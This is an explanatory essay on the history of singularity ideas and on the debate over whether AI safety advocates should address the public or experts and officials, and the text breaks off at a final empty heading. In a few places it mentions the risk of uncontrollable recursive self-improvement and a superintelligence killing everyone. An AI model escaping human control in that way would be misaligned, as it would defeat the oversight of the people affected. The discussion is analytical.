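# Public understanding of AI and the singularity, and whether technical communities should address mass audiences

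## The singularity, the people who wrote about it, and the public

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. Many writers on the subject think the future beyond that point is hard to predict. The idea took shape among mathematicians, science-fiction writers and computer enthusiasts between the 1960s and the 1990s, and the people who developed it have disagreed ever since about whom to tell. Some wanted to reach only the programmers, funders and officials who could affect the outcome. Others thought a society could not act on an idea its members had never heard of.

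### Three meanings of one word

I. J. Good, a British statistician, made the oldest version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His audience was small and expert. According to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks at a 1962 conference on biocommunications and a 1963 meeting of electrical engineers.

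The philosopher David Chalmers later broke Good's reasoning into steps that an opponent could deny separately. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, began with AI as intelligent as an average human, which he expected within centuries. Within decades, that would lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and within further decades to AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant disasters, lack of motivation or active prevention, such as a society deciding against a singularity and stopping the research. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, which Chalmers granted a critic might reject.

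Chalmers distinguished Good's loop from a "speed explosion", which follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that machines take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would, on paper, fit into four years. Physical limits would prevent that, but Chalmers saw no reason to think that human brains come anywhere near those limits.

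Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 magazine article and gave the idea its best-known statement ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. That text, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from a computer, a large network that "wakes up", people working so closely with machines that they count as superhuman, or biology. Vinge cared less about the route than about the consequences, because he thought our old models would fail once greater minds drove events. He had already noticed this in science fiction, where writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept reaching a point they could not see past.

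Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose popular books brought the word to a wide readership, used it differently. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on a "law of accelerating returns", under which progress compounds because each stage of technology supplies the means for the next and cheaper technology attracts more investment. He illustrated it with a lake where lily pads double in number every few days. The owner thinks it safe to go on holiday while they cover less than one percent of the water, but seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it.

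Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. Measured at the pace of the year 2000, the twentieth century would then amount to about twenty years of progress, and the twenty-first to about 20,000 years. He conceded that an exponential curve never reaches infinity. In his view, the singularity would be a break in history only from the perspective of unenhanced humans, and most of the interesting developments would come from people merging with their machines.

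Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people run these three ideas together. He wrote that the ideas support one another in mild form but contradict one another in strong form. For example, anyone who extends present growth curves to 2099, as Kurzweil's method invites, assumes that smarter-than-human minds will neither baffle us, as Vinge said they must, nor make growth faster than the curves predict, as Good's loop implies.

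Vinge's version is perhaps the hardest to defend in its strong form. Yudkowsky used chess to argue for it. To know where the computer Deep Blue will move, he said, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But you can still predict that it will win. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) had raised a similar doubt in *Singularity*, a thread on an enthusiasts' mailing list, using insects as his example. Butterflies understand nothing about people, yet they avoid large animals, so their picture of us is accurate enough to keep them alive. Humans might likewise foresee a few plain facts about beings more intelligent than themselves.

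Four days later, in the same thread, the economist Robin Hanson complained that lots of people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge then said he meant only that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for some years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson, who had hoped for a theory definite enough to criticise, gave up. So the enthusiasts had no single doctrine to pass on to the public, even if they had wanted to.

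Yudkowsky was more annoyed by retellings further from the source. Someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, he wrote, misses all three theses, and concludes that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge nerd thing to happen. He had some grounds for complaint. Scientific American's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, opened by grouping his beliefs with the resurrection of Jesus, as things that smart people believe and the interviewer finds preposterous. Careful authors left things out too. Good had said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted this condition, while Kurzweil and Chalmers both ended the quotation just before it.

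Researchers still use Good's term "intelligence explosion." In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops: one that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both of these and faster chip production.

### Superintelligence, AGI and the present

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Companies do not qualify, and neither does the scientific community, because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

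Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, sets a lower bar. It means an AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level. Researchers disagree about how to measure that. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that the criteria for AGI had kept shifting and tried to fix them. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human abilities are not themselves general, so comparison with humans cannot define generality.

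In September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including spam filters. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same departmental web pages, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Americans who are asked about superintelligence may now think of either AI in general or AI that far surpasses human intelligence.

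These ideas no longer concern a remote future. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. Methods for controlling these systems remain imperfect. Giella reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and found it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", another name for Good's loop.

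### The communities

The Extropians gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988, and the mailing list where Finney, Hanson and Vinge argued. They favoured life extension, cryonics, AI and mostly libertarian politics. Their definition of the singularity differed from all three above. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, used the word for the moment when progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down.

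Yudkowsky, who was also on the list, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It ran conferences, came to focus on making superintelligent AI safe, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The site's reference entry on the singularity still gives a range of meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

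Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Many of its members came to rank advanced AI among the leading existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The movement's donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety. The field is now larger and more conventional, with researchers in companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

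For decades, the people who wrote about the singularity mostly addressed one another, though in public. Chalmers observed in 2010 that the discussion had taken place largely outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He blamed academics' reluctance to take part on the subject's speculative flavour.

### What "public understanding" can mean

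A woman who recognises the word "superintelligence" from a headline may only have heard of the idea. If she can explain that Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines, she also knows what the idea involves. If she tells a pollster that governments should ban superintelligence, she has an opinion, even if she can't explain anything about it. If she calls her representative or changes her vote over it, she cares enough to act. Salience is political scientists' term for how much an issue matters to people when nobody is asking them about it.

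The distinctions matter because the evidence is lopsided. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) draws on a database of 189 opinion surveys about AI. About 88 percent of the questions asked what people know or believe, 4 percent what they feel and 7 percent what they do. Many of the surveys assumed that respondents were familiar with AI, and those that asked about knowledge often had people rate their own. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that people's support for a use of AI, or lack of it, is a poor guide to whether that attitude will affect their political behavior, so a poll can show a large majority for a policy that would decide very few people's votes.

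### Two models of talking to the public

Research on science communication offers two accounts of what goes wrong between specialists and the public. In the deficit model, people resist or misjudge science because they lack information, so specialists should supply it. In the dialogue model, people bring their own knowledge and values and judge the institutions that address them as well as the message, so specialists have to listen and may have to change their minds.

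Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, made the standard case against the deficit model in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the Cumbrian hills. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall within about three weeks, but it stayed high. They had based their prediction on clay soils, which bind caesium, whereas the hills have acid peat, from which grass could still absorb it and pass it on to the sheep.

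The scientists then tested a mineral that might bind the caesium by penning sheep on treated plots. Farmers objected that hill sheep do badly in pens. The scientists ignored the objection and later abandoned the trial. Many of the farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant and remembered official secrecy about a fire there in 1957, and they came to suspect that the plant had caused part of the contamination.

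An information campaign would have done little for those farmers. They knew things about the land and the animals that the scientists did not, and their distrust came from seeing officials be confident and wrong. The parallel with AI is limited, because nobody has the experience of superintelligence that a farmer can have of sheep. But people have long experience of employers, technology companies and governments, and they will use it when they decide whom to believe about AI.

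### The dispute

Vinge would have seen little need for a campaign. He expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace as the event drew nearer. He reckoned that radical ideas had taken decades to enter the culture in the 1960s, but took about eighteen months by the time he was writing. He also did not think that public alarm could stop the singularity. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, competition would keep the work going, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. But he accepted that people could still shape the initial conditions, which gives some reason to consider whom to tell.

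Arguments about outreach usually conflate two claims. The factual claim is that ideas about the singularity won't reach the public, or will reach it in distorted form, unless specialists deliberately spread them. The strategic claim is that specialists gain more than they lose by addressing everyone. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone may agree that the public misunderstands the singularity but still think that correcting the misunderstanding would attract the wrong people or provoke bad laws. Someone else may think, as Vinge did, that the ideas will spread without help, but still want specialists to take part in the public discussion when they do.

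## How the early singularity movement chose its audience

In November 1996 a member of the Extropian mailing list urged the others to spread their ideas like a brushfire, starting with the people best placed to pass them on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, asked the list in *Extropian Form Letter* (1996) to help outline a standard introduction to the singularity that any member could turn into an article, a letter or a pamphlet. He expected the idea of the singularity to catch on faster than the Extropians' whole philosophy because it was smaller and easier to remember.

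### The form letter

Yudkowsky's draft had fifteen points and the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He explained his choices later that evening. The doubling of computer power came first because it was the easiest argument to follow. A "doomsday faction" would hold readers' attention with a threat. An "uploading faction", people who hoped to transfer their minds into computers, would then make the future attractive again. He wanted this because he did not want the federal government to ban nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. He kept the warning that self-copying nanomachines might destroy the planet, partly because readers had a right to know and partly because it would grab their attention.

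He also wanted to avoid the word "Extropian" wherever possible. This was sensible, because the year before, the Observer had run McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) under a line that called the group a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

Hal Finney doubted the letter's content because he thought that AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s and that nobody could say when it would arrive. He added that if people cannot understand life after the singularity, they cannot promise that it will be more meaningful. Yudkowsky answered that everyone on the list already knew such objections and that an introduction had no room for them. He said the sole goal was for the idea to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP". He called this work "memetic engineering", after the term "meme", which means an idea that people copy from one another.

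Damien Sullivan (1996), who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to reach the masses or sophisticated technical people. In response to the line about the majority of the human race, he asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would react to the package.

Yudkowsky protested that Sullivan was treating an engineering problem as philosophy, but Sullivan's objection was practical. He wrote that the most useful readers are also the most likely to think about what they read. If they find it silly that the letter stretches the past growth of computer power into a prophecy, they will discount the rest of the argument too. He also admitted to a "bias toward truth and honesty." And he worried about who would respond to the letter. Whoever set off the singularity might shape its outcome, and he thought his chances of survival were better with "nice" people than with Nazi scientists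 or paranoid survivalists. Better writing would not have solved that problem, since an accurate letter can also reach the wrong people.

The technical writer Kennita Watson (1996), who had run for office several times as a Libertarian, thought that readers would remember only the catchphrase. Watson warned that "History is about to end" would sound like a crackpot's placard and might inspire some group to try to kill everyone, and advised writing about new beginnings instead. Yudkowsky gratefully accepted this as the only practical advice he had received. But Watson had also said that people want to be in control and do not want a juggernaut to run them over. Yudkowsky could think of no way around that "without just plain lying", so he settled for trying to put it nicely.

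When a correspondent suggested studying Hitler's propaganda as an example of ideas that spread well, Yudkowsky refused to build self-righteousness into the message, even if the idea would die out without it. But if the idea was going to become self-righteous anyway, he might add a small dose to keep out worse kinds.

### The Plan to Singularity

By the end of 1999 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to reach the majority of the human race, at least not yet. On New Year's Day 2000 he announced *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a document of some 400 kilobytes on how to bring about the singularity, with 2010 as the target date. He proposed to set off Good's loop with a "seed AI", a program that would start below human level. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could kill everyone, possibly within a few years, and he thought a superhuman mind might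 prevent that if it came first.

The early movement aimed to hasten the singularity. Many of the same people later concluded that a superintelligent machine would probably kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, asks the public to help stop it from being built. In 2000 Yudkowsky considered public alarm a drawback because it could slow the project down, but that same effect could now help MIRI.

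Yudkowsky wanted publicity to attract supporters without creating organised opposition. He planned to present the complete idea to internet tycoons and programmers, and to tell other technology enthusiasts, including science-fiction fans and readers of Wired, that the singularity belonged to them too. He worried about how many other people would react, including politicians, Greenpeace, television reporters, televangelists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs. He wrote that the easiest path would need rich believers in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians", "no fad television programs about the Singularity", and opponents of technology who were busy with something else.

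He did not think this would happen, because it required everyone outside a small minority to never hear about the singularity, disbelieve it, or keep it to themselves. He thought the idea was too powerful for that, and felt that "if we don't spread it, someone else will". He therefore saw little point in toning down the advanced web pages, since hostile readers would accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity whatever it wrote. He was certain that frightening versions of the idea would circulate, so favourable ones needed to reach people first or spread faster. The ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out also became "somewhat moot", because everyone would find out eventually.

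That last step is weak because it addresses only a complaint about secrecy, and the average guy might also complain that he had no say. A truck driver who learns about the project once it is well under way still cannot do much about it.

Yudkowsky planned to get around the public's objections if it raised any. He thought an enforceable American ban on AI research was unlikely unless the singularity became a major public issue. In case of hostile laws, he wanted to keep backups of the work in several countries and be willing to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He thought it might even have to continue in secret, with anonymous contributors submitting encrypted code. He had already dropped a plan to run the final program on computers across the internet, largely because it would have been a tempting target for regulation and protest.

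He divided the campaign into three stages:

- **Short term.** Find founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers", through outlets such as the programmers' news site Slashdot and two science-fiction magazines.
- **Middle term.** Win over Silicon Valley in a "Silicon Crusade", once the institute existed and looked reputable. This meant articles in Wired and well-known converts such as Eric S. Raymond, an advocate of open-source software. Yudkowsky had given up on approaching such people directly, because most had a policy of don't-call-us-we'll-call-you.
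- **Long term.** Prepare the general public, but only when this became necessary or when the institute could afford a public row.

He saw that the third stage had a problem, because the institute's opponents would speak first if it waited for a controversy to break out. But if the singularity could arrive without ever becoming a matter of public policy, he wrote, "I think maybe we should" let it.

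### A thousand readers per recruit

Yudkowsky estimated that it takes at least 1,000 readers to produce one person who will help, counting only those who read the piece, not everyone who bought the magazine. A preselected audience already comfortable with radical technology might produce one for every 100 readers.

Suppose that an article reaches 20,000 such readers. On these figures it produces at most 200 recruits. An article in a general newspaper needs 200,000 readers to match that, and with a million readers it produces up to 1,000 recruits, five times as many. In general, if *G* is the size of the general audience and *S* the size of the preselected one, the general audience yields more recruits whenever

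*G* / 1,000 > *S* / 100, which is to say whenever *G* > 10 × *S*.

A national newspaper or a television programme could easily beat a specialist magazine by more than that.

Yudkowsky's estimate was rough because he took it from one of his own websites, whose visitors had presumably come out of interest in the subject, and he was unsure how the rate varied between audiences. If newspaper readers were ten times less promising than those visitors, the general audience would have to be a hundred times larger, not ten times. But recruitment alone gave him no reason to avoid the public, and he said that "any source of eyeballs" was useful.

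He did not need a mass audience to find recruits. The institute would start with one or two developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff, and at one recruit per 100 readers, 2,400 well-chosen readers would supply 24 people. He did not need the public's money either, because nonprofits that ask for small donations typically still get 80 percent of their funds from a few large donors. Addressing everyone would also take resources that the institute did not have, especially if it caused controversy.

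The remaining concern was opposition, and Yudkowsky had no estimate of how many opponents a general audience would produce to compare with his estimate of helpers. Reaching 1,000 general readers may be worthwhile if it yields one helper and one determined opponent, but probably isn't if it yields one helper and twenty opponents. Without such an estimate, his preference for a quiet approach rested on a guess about the political reaction.

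### Leaving things out without lying

Yudkowsky planned three kinds of writing, because even specialist magazines have limited space and readers who meet the whole idea at once may run "screaming into the night". Articles, interviews and any page that outsiders link to would introduce the subject and send interested readers to fuller websites. Those websites would then direct readers to pages for people already committed. He had written one of that last kind, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), which he opens by regretting that it is for people who know the issues well enough to have taken a position.

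The introductory articles had to follow a rule that he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave out details and even the scale of what is coming, but the logic and the emotions must still hold once the reader knows everything. In his example, a writer who expects superhuman AIs to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule may not describe a group of slightly improved humans making helpful scientific discoveries, because that would be a lie. But the writer may stay vague about what kind of help is coming, so that each reader imagines as much as they can bear. Readers who later learn the rest will think they had pictured it badly, and will not feel deceived.

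The rule is stricter than most advertising, but its weakness is that it assumes scale makes no difference to the moral argument. Someone could welcome help from cleverer scientists and still refuse to let a machine take the Earth apart. That person's answer depends entirely on the scale, which the vague version hides.

Yudkowsky was cautious for the more ordinary reason that people misquote. A reader can follow a long argument but cannot repeat it to friends, so an introduction has to be harmless even when someone passes on only the highlights in the wrong order. He wrote that he had learned this "the hard way" from a sympathetic journalist.

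### Future shock levels

Yudkowsky judged how much an introduction could safely contain with a scale he had devised in 1999, which ranks people by the most radical technology they can consider calmly.

| Level | Technologies a person takes in stride | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Those in everyday use | Most people, including politicians and journalists |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers, early adopters, readers of Wired |
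| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians |
| SL4 | The singularity and minds far beyond human | Singularitarians, and few others |

He advised against jumps of more than two levels. An article for SL1 or SL2 readers could discuss nanotechnology and AI but should leave out godlike superintelligences. Most people were at SL0, and he thought it impossible to say much about the singularity without SL3 material, so any account for a general audience would have to exceed his limit by one level.

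The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, took up the scale and called it "a key tool of memetic engineering". It declined to endorse any level as correct and suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that other users were applying the levels to whatever fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them. By his definition, New Age believers were at about SL −3, because pyramids could still impress them.

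A later critic on LessWrong thought that the levels mostly reflected a mistake in how people imagine the future. People picture only the likeliest outcome when they should spread their expectations over many. For example, an ignorant forecaster might give molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion a 20 percent chance each, while a better-informed one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 percent. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average. But if they describe only what they think has at least a 50 percent chance, the first describes a future with no change and looks like SL0, while the second describes a world with molecular manufacturing and looks like SL3.

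If that is right, some people at SL0 need better information about which technologies are feasible more than they need protection from shock. The critic exempted SL4, where the shock comes from the consequences of a single technology. One reply pointed out that the scale was about comfort, not belief, so the criticism applies better to how people used the scale than to Yudkowsky's original definition.

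Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and author of *The Spike*, a popular book on the singularity, had more experience with the people at the bottom of the table. In 1998 he spoke about greatly extended lifespans on a writers' festival panel with the physicist Paul Davies. Broderick (1998) told the list he was surprised that most of the questions afterwards were for him, "many of them incredulous, naturally, but all intrigued". He had also placed an article in a Jesuit magazine.

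Broderick took it personally when Yudkowsky condensed the Plan's advice into ten mock commandments, *Memetics* (2000). In the first, Yudkowsky told writers to ask their readers to take the subject seriously, and not to feign incredulity themselves. Broderick had deliberately pretended to share the ordinary reader's disbelief before suggesting that the idea might not be so crazy. Decades of writing for the public had taught him that most readers smirk and turn the page when someone announces such things outright.

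Yudkowsky asked whether the readers who turned the page were people he cared about or "the guys who I'd rather stayed in the dark". He also asked whether Broderick had ever seen anyone do it, how much future shock it took, and how feigned disbelief was supposed to make an argument more convincing. He admitted he could not answer the equivalent questions about his own method. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2000) agreed that too many of their circle scared people away or came across as "space cadets". Nobody in the exchange had tested either approach, so Broderick was relying on his experience and Yudkowsky on his principles.

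### Those who went to the public

Ray Kurzweil was already telling the public about the singularity while Yudkowsky was planning when to do so. Large commercial publishers released his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Kurzweil ignored the rule about two levels and presented nanotechnology, uploading and superhuman AI to ordinary book buyers, with dates and graphs. He seems to have relied on readers already knowing some of the evidence, since anyone who had owned several computers had seen them improve along the early part of his curve.

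The books also reached the thoughtful readers Sullivan had worried about, and some reacted as he had predicted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to *The Singularity Is Near* with a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He granted that nanobots and superintelligent AIs were possible within a century but thought them less likely than their admirers supposed. He added that there were still wars, diseases and elections to attend to in the meantime.

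The Singularity Institute started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, with Kurzweil among the speakers. The event was open to anyone interested, which is still narrower than a mass audience. In early 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Summit was making a small profit. They listed "evangelism" among their main activities, meaning interesting more people in their work and preparing to recruit a research team. Karnofsky noticed that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed the institute's mission. The institute's funding came much as the Plan had expected. It had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

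Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008, chose a different audience again. It taught short courses on fast-moving technologies to executives and would-be founders, who had the means to build things. It resembled Yudkowsky's Silicon Crusade in its choice of audience, but said much less about superintelligence. In 2012 it agreed to buy the Summit from the Singularity Institute.

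In 2010 Ayesha and Parag Khanna, who sympathised with the movement, wrote in Big Think that most of the public had still not heard what was coming. They blamed futurists who talked about technical details and never explained what progress would mean for ordinary people, which left that job to film-makers. They recommended the advice of Robert Tercek, a media consultant who had worked with Oprah Winfrey. He had told a conference at Harvard that summer to avoid jargon, "freaks" and "weirdness", to appeal to emotion before intellect, and to talk about today as well as the future.

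### The argument of 2010

The same summer, a graduate student in mathematics argued on LessWrong that the Singularity Institute was doing harm. The student cared about existential risk and had met many clever people who might have cared too. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky found some of his claims not credible, and their dislike of the claims had put them off the cause as well. The student cited an interview in which Yudkowsky named the colleague who would have to find his replacement if a meteorite hit him. Listeners could easily take this as a claim that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. Even if that were true, they couldn't check it, and it sounded like a bid for status.

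The student concluded from this that donations to the institute probably increased existential risk, and that donors should withhold their money until the staff became more careful about what they said in public.

The student had raised the matter privately with Michael Vassar, the institute's president, and understood him to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be of use. On this account, Vassar expected the best readers to stay, contrary to Sullivan's 1996 argument that they would be the first to leave if the message was careless.

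Many people who replied accepted that there was a problem but disliked the remedy. Some thought hiding strange beliefs would be dishonest, and would fail because someone would always ask what the institute really thought. Others had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, and his willingness to say odd things openly had helped win them over. One defender of the institute preferred a few excellent allies to many who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing, but still wanted the idea to spread. The defender's reasoning, like the Plan's, was that the top 5 percent of a larger audience is more people.

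A newcomer asked why ordinary people needed to be aware of the issue. People can respond to climate change by using less energy or voting differently, the newcomer argued, but only a small group of researchers would ever build a superintelligent AI. The newcomer then suggested that outrageous claims might even help with fundraising. People who think an organization is mad give it nothing, but they would also give nothing if they had never heard of it, so claims that divide opinion can still increase donations. This reasoning assumes that contempt does no other harm, but the student complained that people who despised the institute stopped listening to anyone else on the subject. Another reply named groups whose awareness could matter a great deal, including government funders, technology companies, military decision-makers and young people choosing careers.

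Both sides were generalising from people they knew. The student had met doubters at graduate school, while the defenders were, almost by definition, people whom the institute had not driven away. Karnofsky's interview a few months later gives some support to a third view, that toning down the claims would have made very little difference to a listener like him. He already accepted many of the institute's most controversial beliefs, including the danger of AI, but its staff had accomplished little that he found impressive. He advised them to earn credibility through publications, patents or useful products.

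In February 2014, the student added a note to the top of the post retracting part of the argument. The student wrote that it had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the concerns, though legitimate, were less important than they had seemed. The institute had also changed a good deal since 2010, and the criticisms no longer applied.

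## The case for addressing experts and officials

In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that politicians would leave the singularity alone. But most people who now want specialists to address a select audience want governments to regulate advanced AI, and they think officials will do it better if voters are not watching closely.

Addressing experts and officials has been the usual approach in AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) describes an "inside game" in which advocates take jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and press for caution from there. They could cite as successes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. By November 2025, however, President Trump had rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. The Philadelphia Inquirer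 (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over the past decade, and called the recent turn to social media videos a change of strategy.

### Three arguments for a narrow audience

The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* sets out the basic case. It leans towards addressing policymakers and experts, but allows that some people may be better suited to addressing the public.

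The author worries most about partisanship. If the public splits into "pro-safety" and "anti-safety" camps along party lines, advocates will find it harder to work with the party that opposes them. The party that supports them will fit the cause to its own ideology and neglect concerns that don't fit. It is also harder to stay honest when trying to persuade millions of people. The author blames polarisation mainly on people outside government who make money from anger, and argues that politicians of both parties cooperate on many issues that voters ignore, such as corn subsidies and copyright extensions.

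These examples are awkward because corn growers and copyright owners have organised lobbies, which do well when nobody else is paying attention. An issue can stay non-partisan and still be decided in favour of the groups that meet with officials. AI companies have lobbies too. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers, cites a count of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

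The forum post also concedes that AI has already become political, although safety advocates did little to make it so. A few people arguing on X may be enough to make an issue political. Studies of polarisation can test the remaining claim, that public campaigns would make the division worse.

Voters also rarely respond to remote and strange risks, because they attend to what affects their daily lives. The author expects most people to care about catastrophic AI risk only once AI has done concrete and severe harm, which may be too late. A footnote quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that pandemics and asteroids come in many sizes, so a society will probably suffer a small one before a very large one. Unaligned AI, he says, may cause either a full catastrophe or none.

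*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults that gives this some support. After reading about different harms from AI, people were least willing to act on human extinction, which scored 14 out of 100. But the trial compared AI's harms only with one another, so it suggests that extinction is a poor subject to open with, not that voters can't care about AI. Climate change is a better counterexample, since people have campaigned for decades about damage that lay mostly in the future. The forum post's author accepts that this weakens the argument, and that officials, like voters, react more readily to present dangers. The argument therefore depends on officials being less short-sighted than voters.

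According to one argument, technical communities sometimes do better to address experts and officials than the public. On this view, governments are best at handling risks that bureaucrats deal with quietly and without popular demand, such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts. American export controls and Biden's executive order on AI also seemed to owe little to voters. Officials have their own reasons to act early, including avoiding later controversies and protecting national power. Persuading them directly is also quicker than changing millions of minds and waiting for policy to follow, which matters a great deal if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

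Asteroids are an easy case, though, because nobody profits from an impact, so nobody lobbies against preventing one. Strict limits on advanced AI would cost some very valuable companies a lot of money, and Transformer reported that investors and technology executives had put more than $100 million into a network of political committees to support pro-AI candidates and oppose others. Presidents can also act faster without seeking voters' support, but their successors can reverse those actions the same way, as happened with Biden's order.

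### Officials who have not heard the argument

One argument for talking to officials doesn't involve keeping anything from the public. CeSIA's head estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This group includes the advisers, staffers and journalists around a leader, because a president's opinion is roughly the average of the advisers', and because someone has to draft and enforce any law.

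*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* ranks policymakers by level. At Level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1 they are convinced of it, at Level 2 they push for action, and at Level 3 they push even when it costs them something. By July 2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, but the author counted only about three at Level 3. The post says the number of members discussing these topics doubled roughly every 5.5 months. That looks too fast, because if the number grew from a handful in early 2023 (say, five) to 40 about forty months later, it doubled only once every year or slightly longer.

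The estimate about the top 1,000 is based largely on one person's meetings, and the author warns readers that CeSIA does the work the post recommends. The author also considers public pressure a separate and useful way to influence politicians.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has tried briefing lawmakers on a larger scale. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the originator of its campaign, reports that it briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed a statement on extinction risk and binding regulation. Experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive to this message. A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and that 33 MPs had signed another motion critical of AI. The critic also looked up five of the signatories and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. The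 campaign showed that legislators will listen, but signing a statement commits them to little, and the experts may still be right about how hard it is to get a law passed.

Warning powerful people can also backfire. A commenter on *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a post about ControlAI's plans to stop artificial superintelligence, argued that some of the elites who heard AI was dangerous decided to build it. The commenter's example was Elon Musk, whose early emails show he worried about the risk and who later helped start OpenAI.

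Experts also lose much of their advantage when other experts contradict them. A comment on one of Leicht's essays quotes a history of the debate over the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which restricted nuclear tests. The scientists who favoured a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban would work. This weakened both the case for the ban and the public's belief that scientists were objective. AI researchers disagree about extinction risk in much the same way, so an official who defers to experts still has to choose which ones.

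### Leicht's case against a movement

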